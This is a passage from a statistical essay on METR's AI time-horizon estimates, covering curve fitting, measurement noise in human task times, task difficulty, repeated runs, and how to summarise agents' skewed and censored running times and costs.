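The same can happen at the other end of the curve. In his note for METR on the limitations of time horizons, Kwa writes that two parameters are too few to fit the top and bottom of the curve separately, so a system that improves on tasks it usually fails can end up with a lower 80% horizon. He would prefer a flexible curve whose only constraint is that it falls as tasks get longer. METR had not adopted one, partly because it wanted a method that people could easily understand and partly because the 80% horizon was originally "kind of an afterthought".

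A mistake in METR's own code had a related effect. Until 3 March 2026, the program did not simply maximise the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability of the observed results). It maximised

10 × log-likelihood − beta²

The second term is a penalty on steep curves, a form of regularisation. It made all the curves slightly too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of strong systems, lowered those of weak ones, and generally lowered 80% horizons. Correcting the mistake reduced recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR's code still includes the penalty, but it now multiplies the log-likelihood by 100,000 instead of 10, so the penalty has no practical effect.

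### Other success curves

Barry fitted about a dozen alternatives to the standard curve. Some keep the logistic shape but limit how much easy tasks can distort the fit. One multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that even a trivial task has a predicted failure rate of at least 1 in 200, a number loosely based on research into human error. Another minimises the squared difference between predicted and actual success rates, so a surprising failure affects the fit much less. A third requires all AI systems to share one value of beta.

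Other alternatives change the curve's shape. The Cauchy curve approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly than the logistic, so it predicts a failure rate of about 1 in 22 for an input at which the logistic predicts 1 in 1,000. The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis and treats failure at a task as a death. Barry also tried methods that assume no formula, such as a rolling average of success rates on all tasks within a factor of two of a given length.

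For Opus 4.6, the reasonable alternatives give 50% horizons that differ by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differ by a factor of about 2. Estimates for most systems vary less, because their horizons lie further inside the range of task lengths. The alternatives tend to lower the 50% horizons of recent systems, by up to 35%, and to raise their 80% horizons, by up to 100%.

Barry also applied SIMEX to several of these curves. The table gives his corrected horizons for Opus 4.6 and the uncorrected values that his percentage changes imply.

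| Curve | 50% horizon, uncorrected | 50% horizon, corrected | 80% horizon, uncorrected | 80% horizon, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 70 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 77 minutes | 85 minutes |
| Logistic with a shared slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 96 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 68 minutes | 74 minutes |

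The four uncorrected 50% horizons range from 8.4 to 12 hours, but the corrected ones all lie between 6.8 and 7.9 hours. The shared-slope estimate starts low and changes little, probably because errors in the longest tasks can't flatten the curve for Opus 4.6 alone. The agreement is some evidence for a value near 7 or 8 hours, but the four estimates aren't independent, since they use the same tasks and the same assumed errors. Barry also tried SIMEX on a locally fitted curve with no fixed formula, but with added noise that curve sometimes never crossed 50%.

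Barry tested how well each curve predicts by repeatedly leaving out one family of tasks, fitting the curve to a system's remaining results, and predicting the results he had left out. The shared-slope logistic did best on both his measures of error. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with twelve measures, and the shared-slope logistic beat METR's standard model on all but one.

They then improved the model by replacing the logarithm of human time with a monotone spline, a smooth curve that can bend but never fall. All AI systems share one spline. METR had tried splines before, but with a separate one for each system, which leaves less data to determine each shape. The shared spline is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI system than a 2-minute one. Some of this flatness may come from the time people spend reading instructions.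 The bend changes the horizons of GPT-4-era systems most, and moves some of them outside METR's 95% intervals.

For the strongest systems, the spline and the shared-slope logistic give nearly the same curve. The published 12 hours for Opus 4.6 comes from a model with a separate slope for each system, so this agreement doesn't support it. With the shared slope, the figure is 8.4 hours before any correction for noise. Predictive tests favour the shared slope across all systems together, but for most individual systems, Nguyen and Fithian's comparisons are too noisy to show which model predicts better.

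A curve that predicts success on the left-out tasks better than other curves can still put the 50% horizon too high. The recorded lengths of those tasks have the same kinds of errors as the rest, so the test measures how well a curve predicts success from recorded lengths, not from true lengths. Nguyen and Fithian assume in their analysis that METR has measured human times well. Moss makes a similar assumption in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* and warns that it makes all his intervals too narrow.

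### METR's published intervals and the choice of tasks

Barry replies that reasonable changes to the model generally leave the horizons inside METR's published intervals, and that the choice of tasks is a larger source of uncertainty. Cotra gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours, and all the corrected values in the table lie within it. Two of Barry's more extreme combinations of changes, which correct for noise and exclude all publicly available tasks, give 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 13 minutes, just below the lower limit.

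METR calculates these intervals with a bootstrap that resamples task families, then tasks within them, then attempts at those tasks. Each resampled task keeps its recorded length, including any error, so the intervals already reflect much of the random scatter that the errors cause. This may be why ErnestScribbler's intervals widen by only 14% when he adds the uncertainty in human times.

But a bootstrap can't detect an error that pushes every resampled dataset in the same direction. If noisy lengths make the horizon of Opus 4.6 too long by about half in every resample, the whole interval is too high. Lowering both ends by 36% would give an interval of roughly 3.4 to 42 hours. The bias may still be important even if the corrected value is inside the published interval, because that shows only that the bias is smaller than the sampling uncertainty.

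There is good evidence that the choice of tasks affects the estimated time horizon. When METR (2026) replaced its original suite with the current one, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. In Barry's analysis, leaving out the 34 publicly available tasks cuts the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most other systems, the difference is between 5% and 10%.

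Almost all of that fall comes from the five public RE-Bench problems. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% on one of them and from 25% to 100% on another. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry considers the scores legitimate, since Opus 4.6 is especially good at this kind of optimisation problem. So a few problems whose listed length is only a time limit can move the horizon about as much as Barry's entire correction for noise.

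Some corrections lower the time horizon and others raise it. Barry's correction for noise lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7.6 hours, while counting failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis. Multiplying the two corrections would give a horizon between 9.8 and 11.2 hours, not far below the published figure. Nobody has fitted both together, and they may overlap, so this range is only a reason not to treat 7.6 hours as the true value.

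The problem grows as systems approach the upper end of the suite. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page of measurements, along with a notice that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. More attempts by AI systems would not fix this, so METR would need longer tasks with measured human times, or a model that treats each task's true length as unknown and estimates it together with the success curve. Barry hoped to try a Bayesian model of this kind.

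METR's November 2026 report, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes a section of robustness checks and an appendix on estimating difficulty and timing baseliners. Barry's percentages don't apply to a different set of tasks, because the size of the distortion depends on how widely the true task lengths vary, how many task lengths are estimated, and how close a system's horizon is to the longest task.

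## Tasks of equal length and unequal difficulty

30-minute tasks would not all be equally hard for an AI system even if the human times were perfectly accurate. One task might take a person half an hour because it involves a lot of routine typing, another because it has a trap that the system falls into every time. An 80% success rate "on 30-minute tasks" can therefore mean 80% on a task of typical difficulty for its length, or 80% averaged over all tasks of that length.

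For example, suppose a system's success rate on typical tasks follows METR's curve with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a beta of 2. Suppose also that at every length, a third of tasks are typical, a third are as hard as typical tasks five times as long, and a third are as easy as typical tasks one fifth as long.

| Human time | Easy third | Typical third | Hard third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
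| 60 minutes | 96% | 50% | 4% | 50% |
| 30 minutes | 99% | 80% | 14% | 64% |
| 13 minutes | 99.8% | 96% | 46% | 80% |

On 60-minute tasks, the system succeeds 50% of the time on the typical third. It does 46 percentage points better on the easy third and 46 points worse on the hard third, so its average is also 50%. On 30-minute tasks, it succeeds 80% of the time on the typical third, but it can do only 19 points better on the easy third and does 66 points worse on the hard third, so its average is below 80%. Its 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes for typical tasks and 13 minutes for the average over all tasks.

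The agreement at 50% depends on symmetry between the hard and easy thirds. If the hard third of 60-minute tasks were as difficult as typical 600-minute tasks, and the easy third as difficult as typical 30-minute tasks, the average success rate on 60-minute tasks would be 44%.

Errors in human completion times flatten the success curve through the same kind of averaging. Analysts should try to remove these errors but keep real differences in difficulty in the average, because someone who gives the system a random 30-minute task will encounter those differences.

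### Moss's item-response model

Moss estimated both kinds of 80% horizon with an item-response model, a method that test designers developed for exams. A student's raw percentage depends on which questions happened to be on the exam. The model instead gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. Here the AI systems are the students and the tasks are the questions:

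log-odds of success = discrimination × (ability − difficulty)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. METR's curve has the same form, with the log of the time horizon as the ability and the log of human time as the difficulty. But METR lets the steepness vary between AI systems, not between tasks, and it treats all tasks of the same length as equally difficult. Moss adds a random deviation for each task:

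difficulty = a + b × log(human time) + deviation

Tasks' deviations from the average difficulty for their length follow a bell curve. By Moss's estimate, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. A task two standard deviations harder is as hard as an average task about 23 times as long.

This spread is large, but METR's suite covers a much wider range of lengths. The natural logarithm of 4.7 is 1.55, while the logarithms of the human times have a standard deviation of roughly 3.4. Human time would then account for more than 80% of the variation in difficulty across the suite. This makes it a good guide to which tasks are harder overall, but a much poorer guide to whether a system will pass a particular 30-minute task.

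The two 80% horizons were far apart. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are Kwa's reading of Moss's results, and Kwa was not certain which system they described.

| 80% horizon | Typical difficulty (Moss) | METR's figure | Average over tasks (Moss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 110 minutes | 42 minutes | 5 minutes |

Moss describes the gap as roughly a factor of 10, though it is more than a factor of 20 in both of these rows. He concludes that METR's 80% horizons overstate what AI systems can do by about a factor of 10. He concedes that an average horizon of about 6 minutes for the best systems sounds short, but finds it believable because systems often need several attempts to understand exactly what a user wants. That reason applies less to METR's tasks, which have complete instructions and clear success criteria.

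The spread in difficulty can't produce such a large gap by itself. The gap would be largest for a system that always passes tasks below a certain difficulty and always fails harder ones. Its 80% horizon for typical tasks equals its 50% horizon. On a bell curve, 80% of values lie less than 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, so its 80% horizon for all tasks is 4.7^0.84, or 3.7, times shorter than its 50% horizon. A gentler success curve makes the gap smaller, because random variation between runs also shortens the 80% horizon for typical tasks.

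The rest must come from something else in the model, most likely variation in discrimination between tasks. On a task ten times shorter than its 50% horizon, a system has a 91% chance of success if beta is 1, but only 61% if beta is 0.2. If enough tasks have such flat curves, the average success rate stays below 80% until the tasks are extremely short. METR has only a few results per system on each task, so estimates of each task's discrimination are probably rough.

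### What METR's 80% horizon measures

Moss wrote in the original post that METR's method roughly gives the typical version, but Kwa replied there that it is closer to the average version. When METR fits the logistic curve, the data near one hour include every run on every task of about that length, hard or easy. METR never calculates an average difficulty for each length, so its method cannot produce the typical version.

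Kwa expected a better analysis to raise METR's 80% horizons. Errors in the human times make the curve too shallow, so correcting them would lengthen the 80% horizon and give a better estimate of the average version. Removing the real differences in difficulty as well would lengthen it further, to the typical version, but Kwa agreed with Moss that METR should estimate the average version. By this reasoning, the correct 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 is between 42 and 110 minutes, not 5 minutes.

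Barry agreed with Kwa. An analyst who models differences in difficulty explicitly must then average over them, but the slope of a curve fitted directly to all the runs already reflects them. Moss withdrew his description of METR's figure as the typical version. He still doubted that it was the average version, because he thought it hard to capture that average without calculating it explicitly, and he suggested that it might be something else.

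Kwa and Barry are right about what the curve estimates. Nguyen and Fithian define the success curve as the average version, and a regression of passes and failures on length estimates that version if the curve has the right shape. Moss's doubt is justified to the extent that the shape is wrong. In the three-part example above, the logistic curve that passes through the correct 50% and 80% points has a beta of 0.92 instead of 2. It predicts a 91% success rate on 5-minute tasks, while the true average is 95%. This error is far too small to shift a horizon tenfold.

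A more direct check is to use a curve with no fixed formula. Barry's note for METR includes one that estimates the success rate at each task length from the nearest half of the data, without assuming anything about the difficulty of individual tasks. His published figures imply an 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 of about 67 minutes before any correction for noise, compared with 70 minutes from METR's logistic curve. Opus 4.6 is somewhat stronger than the systems Moss analysed, but the difference is far too small to explain a tenfold gap. If the true average horizon were only a few minutes, Opus 4.6 would fail many more of the 10- to 60-minute tasks than it does.

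Barry had also built his own Bayesian model. He reported under Moss's post that, on the original suite, it gave 80% horizons about twice METR's for the strongest systems. He attributed part of the increase to his choice of data, since his 50% horizons were often higher too. Most of the differences were within the margins of uncertainty.

Barry's and Moss's models both calculate the average version of the horizon, so their disagreement must come from other assumptions. Barry suspected that it came from the tasks whose lengths were only estimated. Moss uses a single spread for all tasks, so if an expert estimates one hour for a task that would take people four, his model counts the error as unexplained difficulty. Barry handled the estimated tasks separately and defined the horizon by tasks with measured human times. Moss accepted that this difference could explain why his average horizons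 were shorter.

The effect looks modest, however. Moss's spread, a factor of 4.7, corresponds to a variance of 2.4 in log time. Barry's error figures imply a variance of 1.1 for an expert estimate and about 0.3 for the geometric mean of two measured times. Subtracting the average error variance, weighted by the number of tasks of each kind and with single-step tasks treated as error-free, lowers the spread to a factor of about 4. Even among tasks with only an estimated length, it would still be about 3. The treatment of discrimination therefore probably matters more.

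Moss thought a better model would also estimate the true human times. But because only one time is published per task, he expected the results to depend heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions, as he believes 80% horizons already do.

### What repeated runs add

A success rate of 50% on two-hour tasks could mean that the system always passes half of them and always fails the rest, or that it has an even chance on each one. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a paper on the reliability of AI agents, correctly objects that METR's horizon doesn't show which is the case. But METR runs each system several times on each task, and the results of those runs can show it.

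GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. This could mean that it had an even chance on every task of about that length, or that it always passed half of them and always failed the other half. METR describes the answer as "somewhere in between". On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 passed every run on about a third, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on every task, it would get the same result in all six runs on only about 3% of tasks, compared with the roughly two thirds observed.

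Nguyen and Fithian made the same comparison for all 26 AI systems and 228 tasks. If the shared-slope logistic curve gave the correct chance of success for every task, and runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would be unanimous. The actual share is 83%. The expected share is as high as 60% because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given system.

Differences in difficulty are the natural explanation for why runs of the same task agree, but runs could also agree because of a shared outside cause, such as a server fault on the day METR launched them. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested this by comparing pairs of runs from the same batch with pairs from different batches. In both versions of METR's suite, same-batch pairs agreed no more than different-batch pairs. However, the test is weak. In simulations with an excess correlation of 0.1,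 it detected the correlation at most 13% of the time.

Nguyen and Fithian's preferred model allows for two kinds of agreement. Each task's difficulty is the sum of three parts:

difficulty = f(log human time) + family effect + task effect

Here f is the spline that all AI systems share. The family effect makes similar tasks similarly hard, and the task effect covers the remaining variation in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian, unlike Moss, use one slope for every task and system. They also add a correlation between a system's runs on the same task, because two systems of equal ability can each reliably solve a task that the other can't. To get a time horizon, they average the success rate over all the difficulties that a new task of a given length might have.

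Nguyen and Fithian also tested 80% horizons on tasks they had left out of the fit. A failure on a task shorter than the estimated horizon adds a penalty of 0.8 points, and a success on a longer task adds 0.2. If a system's average success rate falls steadily with length, the expected penalty is lowest when the horizon is set where that average is 80%, so the test favours the average version of the horizon over the typical one. Their model had a lower average penalty than the shared-slope logistic curve under all three weightings they tried.

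### How much six runs are worth

Since runs on the same task tend to agree, six of them carry less information than single runs on six different tasks. If rho is the correlation between two runs on the same task, then for estimating the average success rate, n runs are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × rho)

independent ones. Suppose GPT-5 always passes a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never passes another third, and has an even chance on the rest. Then rho is 2/3, and six runs are worth 1.4.

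Suppose there are 20 such tasks, with six runs on each. An analyst who treats the 120 runs as independent would calculate a standard error of 4.6 percentage points for the average success rate. The correct figure is 9.5 points if the 20 tasks are a random sample of the tasks that interest us. Unlimited runs on the same 20 tasks would lower it only to 9.1 points, whereas doubling the number of tasks, still with six runs on each, would lower it to 6.7.

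METR's method largely avoids this mistake. Its fit uses each task's observed success rate, so running a task more often doesn't give it more weight. Its bootstrap resamples tasks as well as runs, so the wide published intervals already reflect the limited number of tasks. Barry also tried a model in which runs on the same task are correlated, but he fixed the correlation at 0.1. At a predicted success rate of 50%, all six runs would succeed or all six would fail on only 9% of tasks, far below the two thirds that METR reports for GPT-5.

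Measuring high-reliability horizons takes many more tasks. Kwa estimates in a note for METR that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. A system with a 99% success rate would fail only about three of those in a single run of each, and repeating the runs wouldn't test it on kinds of task that the suite lacks. Faulty tasks would also have to make up much less than 1% of the suite. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, no system could reach 99% at any length, and METR would estimate every system's 99% horizon as zero.

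### Passing every time

For a user who needs dependable results, the chance that a system passes a task k times in a row may be a more relevant measure. *τ-bench*, a benchmark in which agents use software tools to help simulated users, introduced this measure. According to *Beyond pass@1*, OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 61% of single attempts but passed all eight attempts only 25% of the time. If every task had a 61% success rate, the agent would pass all eight attempts about 2% of the time (0.61^8). If it always passed some tasks and never passed the others, it would pass all eight 61% of the time.

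The chance of k successes in a row is at least the single-run success rate raised to the power k, and it is higher whenever tasks differ in difficulty. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) recommends using the gap between the two as a simple test for hidden differences that affect all the runs on a task.

Those differences also limit how much retrying helps. With GPT-5's approximate split into thirds, the chance of at least one success in four attempts is 65%, compared with 94% if every task had a 50% chance of success on each attempt. A user who sees a system fail a task three times has good reason to think it will fail again.

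The same measure gives a stricter time horizon: the human completion time at which a system has an even chance of passing a task in all four of four runs. Zhao reports Merlet Echavarría's calculation that this horizon is, on average, 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon in METR's original suite and 2.39 times shorter in the current one.

If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, the reduction would be much larger. A system needs a single-run success rate of 84% to have an even chance of passing all four runs. With a beta between 0.8 and 1, it reaches that rate only on tasks five to eight times shorter than its 50% horizon. If it always passed some tasks and never passed others, the horizon wouldn't shrink at all. The observed reduction falls between these two cases, which is another sign that much of the uncertainty about whether a system will succeed comes from not knowing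 which task it will get.

### Whether the risk of failure changes during a task

Some analysts read the success curve as a record of how AI systems fail while they work. They treat failure like a death in a survival study and calculate the hazard, which is the risk that a system that has not yet failed will fail in the next minute of the task, measured in human time. If the hazard is constant, a system's success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. The observed curves fall more slowly than that on long tasks. Ord therefore abandoned his earlier hypothesis of a constant hazard and concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the hazard declines as a system progresses.

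Differences between tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose the hazard is constant within every task, but the success rate halves with every 30 minutes of task length on half of the tasks and with every 8 hours on the other half.

| Human time | Average success rate | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 100% | |
| 1 hour | 58% | 42% |
| 2 hours | 45% | 23% |
| 3 hours | 39% | 13% |
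| 4 hours | 36% | 10% |

The average success rate falls by a smaller proportion with each extra hour because the easier kind of task makes up a growing share of the successes, not because the system becomes less likely to fail as it works. Once tasks are three hours long, the system almost never passes the difficult kind, so nearly all the remaining successes come from the easier kind.

Zhao proves that this is always possible when beta is 1 or less: any such logistic curve is exactly an average of constant-hazard curves with different rates. Most systems' curves meet this condition. Zhao also considers hazards that change during a task. Let

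chance of success = exp(−D × (t/s)^k)

where t is the human time, D is the task's difficulty and s sets the time scale. The hazard falls during the task if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. Zhao shows that a logistic curve with a given beta is compatible with every k that is at least as large as beta. With a beta of 0.8, the hazard could be falling, constant or rising, and even a perfectly measured curve couldn't tell an analyst which.

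Repeated runs provide the missing information within this model. The chance of passing the same task four times is the single-run chance raised to the fourth power, which replaces D with 4 × D. Lengthening the task by a factor of 4^(1/k) has the same effect, so the four-run horizon is shorter than the ordinary one by that factor. With a constant hazard (k = 1), it would be four times shorter. Merlet Echavarría's ratios of 2.33 and 2.39 correspond to a k of about 1.6, which would mean the hazard rises.

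In Zhao's own analysis of METR's current suite, nine of the ten strongest systems had 95% intervals for k entirely above 1. But when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten did, so the result depends on the tasks whose lengths experts estimated.

Interpreting k as a change in risk during a task also assumes that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a similar assumption on chains of simple arithmetic, where a 48-step task began with exactly the same steps as a 24-step task. In the first experiment, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had a larger drop on tasks of 48 and 96 steps. Much of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which made even the early steps harder.

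If METR's longer tasks also have harder beginnings, success rates will fall faster with length, and k will look larger than it is. The final result of each run can't show this. Zhao recommends recording whether a run is still correct at fixed checkpoints, and designing tasks of different lengths that start the same way.

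## Agents' own running times and costs

A system's time horizon doesn't depend on how long the system itself takes, but evaluators also publish agents' running times and costs. Many of these figures are arithmetic means of skewed data, so the third premise of the argument against the sample mean comes closest to being true here. It is still only partly true, because running times and costs measure effort rather than capability.

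METR doesn't publish exact running times because they depend so heavily on how the model is served and run. Anthropic's fast mode, for example, makes Claude Opus 4.6 generate text 2.5 times as fast as usual, according to the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Tools and other software, rather than the model, take up most of the running time in half of the ten agent applications analyzed in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026). In one that operates a desktop computer, the simulated desktop accounts for over 70% of the time, so a faster test machine would make the same agent look quicker.

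Evaluators can avoid the effect of serving speed by counting tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, but token counts are a poor guide to cost. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) describes an experiment in which removing 38% of the tokens returned by tools raised the bill by 7%, because the agent took extra turns to recover the missing information. It also cites a 2.5-fold difference in cost per finished feature between agent programs using the same model. Prices also differ between models. In *AgentTime* (2026), a study of whether agents can control how long they work, the same 666 runs cost about $3,000 with OpenAI's Sol, $9,000 with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and $12,000 with OpenAI's Astra.

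### How much running times and costs vary

Agents' running times and costs have long tails in published data, but the researchers who collected the data have generally not fitted a lognormal distribution. The sigmas below are therefore rough values implied by the published averages and percentiles.

The best evidence on repeated runs comes from Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* They ran eight models four times on each of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, but some runs used 30 times as many tokens as others on the same problem. Bai and colleagues describe a heavy right tail across problems but don't fit a distribution to it.

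If the costs of repeated runs were lognormal, an average ratio of two between the highest and lowest of four runs would imply a sigma of about 0.33. That is less than half the 0.78 for people doing the same task, and a dozen runs would estimate the mean cost of one problem with a 10% standard error. But if every problem had that sigma, the largest ratio among the 4,000 sets of four runs would be about 7, far below the reported 30. So either the spread differs between problems or the tail is heavier than a lognormal's. Bai and colleagues found that expensive problems also vary more from run to run, which supports the first explanation.

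The reported averages are arithmetic means. For instance, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. With 500 problems, the standard error of a lognormal's mean stays below 10% of the mean unless sigma across problems exceeds about 1.3, so these averages are probably reliable.

Averages are less reliable on smaller benchmarks. *FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) ran each agent once on each of 97 scientific tasks. The table shows some of the agents' running times in minutes. The last two columns give the sigma that a lognormal would need to match the published figures.

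| System | Median | Mean | 90th percentile | Sigma from mean and median | Sigma from 90th percentile and median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | 22.8 | 46.1 | 1.46 | 1.39 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 14.0 | 21.8 | 35.0 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16.9 | 28.4 | 71.9 | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| Apodex 1.1, as a team of agents | 54.9 | 112.8 | 272.2 | 1.20 | 1.25 |

The two sigmas would agree for a lognormal, and they roughly do for every system except Terra. A lognormal with a sigma of 1.39 also predicts that about 7 of Sol's runs would last more than an hour, and 7 did. For Terra, a lognormal with a sigma of 0.71 predicts about 2 such runs, but there were 5. The lognormal is a plausible rough model for most of these systems, although a few summary figures are a weak test of it. Each agent ran each task only once, so the sigmas combine differences between tasks with differences between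 runs of the same task. *AgentTime* has the same limitation because its agents repeated very few runs.

Terra's median running time is almost twice Sol's, but its mean is a minute shorter, so their ranking depends on which average is used. With a sigma of about 1.4 and 97 tasks, the standard error of Sol's mean is around 25%, or nearly 6 minutes, so a one-minute difference is too small to show which system is faster on average. The difference between the medians is much too large to be due to chance.

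Most of these runs also failed. Sol passed 20 of the 97 tasks and Terra 15, so *FrontierChallenge*'s total running times come to 1.8 hours per pass for Sol and 2.4 hours for Terra. The mean times don't show this difference because they count failed and successful runs alike.

Everyday use produces an even longer tail. Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median has stayed around 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. A lognormal distribution with this median and the later percentile would have a sigma of about 1.3 and a mean of just under two minutes.

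Anthropic published percentiles but no fitted distribution, and a single lognormal would probably fit them poorly. If a lognormal had broadened enough to raise the 99.9th percentile this much, its 90th percentile would have risen by more than a quarter. But Anthropic reports that nearly every percentile below the 99th remained relatively stable. The growth was therefore concentrated in the very longest turns, perhaps because a small group of users began giving Claude Code more ambitious work. The 99.9th percentile has fallen somewhat since mid-January, and Anthropic thinks rapid growth in the user base may be the reason. A change in who uses the product can change these figures even if the model stays the same.

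The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models with their safeguards disabled could break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) gives a median cost of $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra. All 12 runs succeeded, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

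These two costs aren't enough to tell whether the distribution is lognormal. If it is, and the quickest run was also the cheapest, sigma would be roughly 0.7 and the mean about $220. Twelve runs would then cost about $2,700, compared with the $2,000 estimated from the median. The median is still a good measure of what a typical successful attack costs.

### Runs that stop before the task is done

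Evaluators have to stop an agent eventually, and the runs they stop are censored, like the unfinished attempts of METR's baseliners. Suppose an agent would always succeed given enough time, and its running times on a task are lognormal with a median of 1 hour and a sigma of 1.5. The true mean is then 3.08 hours. The table shows what evaluators using different time limits would find with unlimited data.

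| Time limit | Share of runs that succeed | Mean if stopped runs are dropped | Mean if stopped runs count at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 0.41 hours | 0.71 hours |
| 4 hours | 82% | 1.06 hours | 1.58 hours |
| 8 hours | 92% | 1.53 hours | 2.06 hours |
| 24 hours | 98% | 2.29 hours | 2.66 hours |

Dropping the stopped runs removes the slowest ones, so the average is far too low. If they are instead counted at the limit, as if each had been about to succeed, the average is still too low. Even with a 24-hour limit, which stops only one run in 59, the average is 14% too low. The median is correct, at one hour, even with a four-hour limit.

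Counting stopped runs at the limit correctly gives a narrower quantity, the agent's average running time when the evaluator stops it after four hours. Statisticians call this the restricted mean. It is much easier to estimate because no run can exceed the limit. In this example, a 10% standard error takes about 82 runs with a four-hour limit and 849 without one. The restricted mean is often the right measure of spending, since the evaluator knows what each stopped run cost and lacks only the cost of reaching a success.

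Runs often stop at different times, and then a Kaplan–Meier curve, the standard tool of survival analysis, makes better use of them. Suppose one agent makes five attempts at a task. It succeeds after 1, 2 and 4 hours, a server fault ends another run after 3 hours, and the last run is still unsuccessful at the 8-hour limit. The curve tracks the estimated share of runs that have not yet succeeded:

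- After 1 hour, one of five runs succeeds, which leaves 80%.
- After 2 hours, one of the remaining four succeeds, which leaves 80% × 3/4 = 60%.
- After 3 hours, the faulty run drops out and the curve stays at 60%.
- After 4 hours, one of the remaining two succeeds, which leaves 60% × 1/2 = 30%.

The estimated median is 4 hours, where the curve first falls below 50%. The area under the curve up to 8 hours gives a restricted mean of 4.2 hours. Dropping the two unfinished runs would give a mean of 2.3 hours, and treating them as finished when they stopped would give 3.6 hours.

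As with people's unfinished attempts, the method assumes that the reason a run stopped had nothing to do with how it was going. This assumption is reasonable when a server fault ends the run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that a similar fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt on Zero Energy after eleven successes. Such faults still don't justify analysing only completed runs, because longer runs have more time in which a fault can occur.

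The assumption fails when someone stops a run because it is going badly. In Anthropic's data, 17% of user interruptions happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Bai and colleagues found that models generally use more tokens on problems none of them solve than on problems all of them solve. For Kimi-K2, the difference was about two million tokens. An agent that has already used many tokens may therefore be stuck, which makes the curve too optimistic.

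A run that ends in a wrong answer needs different treatment from a censored run, because it can no longer succeed. If the agent in the example had submitted a wrong answer after 3 hours, treating that run as censored would still give an estimated success rate of 70% within 8 hours, when the correct figure is three out of five, or 60%. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) sets the time to success to infinity for runs that never succeed. The mean is then infinite for any agent that sometimes fails permanently, but the median is finite as long as more than half of the runs succeed. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy, so it has no finite mean or median cost of success there.

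Lotan and colleagues want to predict an upper limit on the number of steps an agent will need. They show that ignoring predictions whose outcome is unknown makes the limits too low, while counting every stopped run as a missed prediction makes them too high. They instead choose at random which runs to continue and give the observed misses more weight. If they continue a quarter of similar runs, for example, each miss among those counts four times. Among similar runs, chance alone decides which ones stop, so the stopped runs don't differ systematically from those that continue.

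### How the stopping rule changes the mean

A time limit can also reduce the time the agent really needs. Take the same lognormal times, with a median of 1 hour and a mean of 3.08 hours, but now stop every run after an hour and start again from scratch. Lorenz (2017), in *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts*, gives the expected total time. If c is the time limit and p is the chance that a run succeeds within it,

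expected time per success = c × (1 − p)/p + mean time of runs that succeed within c

The first term is the time lost to stopped runs, since (1 − p)/p is the expected number of stopped runs before a success. With a limit of one hour, p is 1/2, so the agent loses an average of one hour before each success. The successful run adds 0.41 hours on average, for a total of 1.41 hours, less than half of the original mean. A limit of about 21 minutes minimizes the expected time per success, at 1.27 hours, even though only 24% of runs succeed that quickly.

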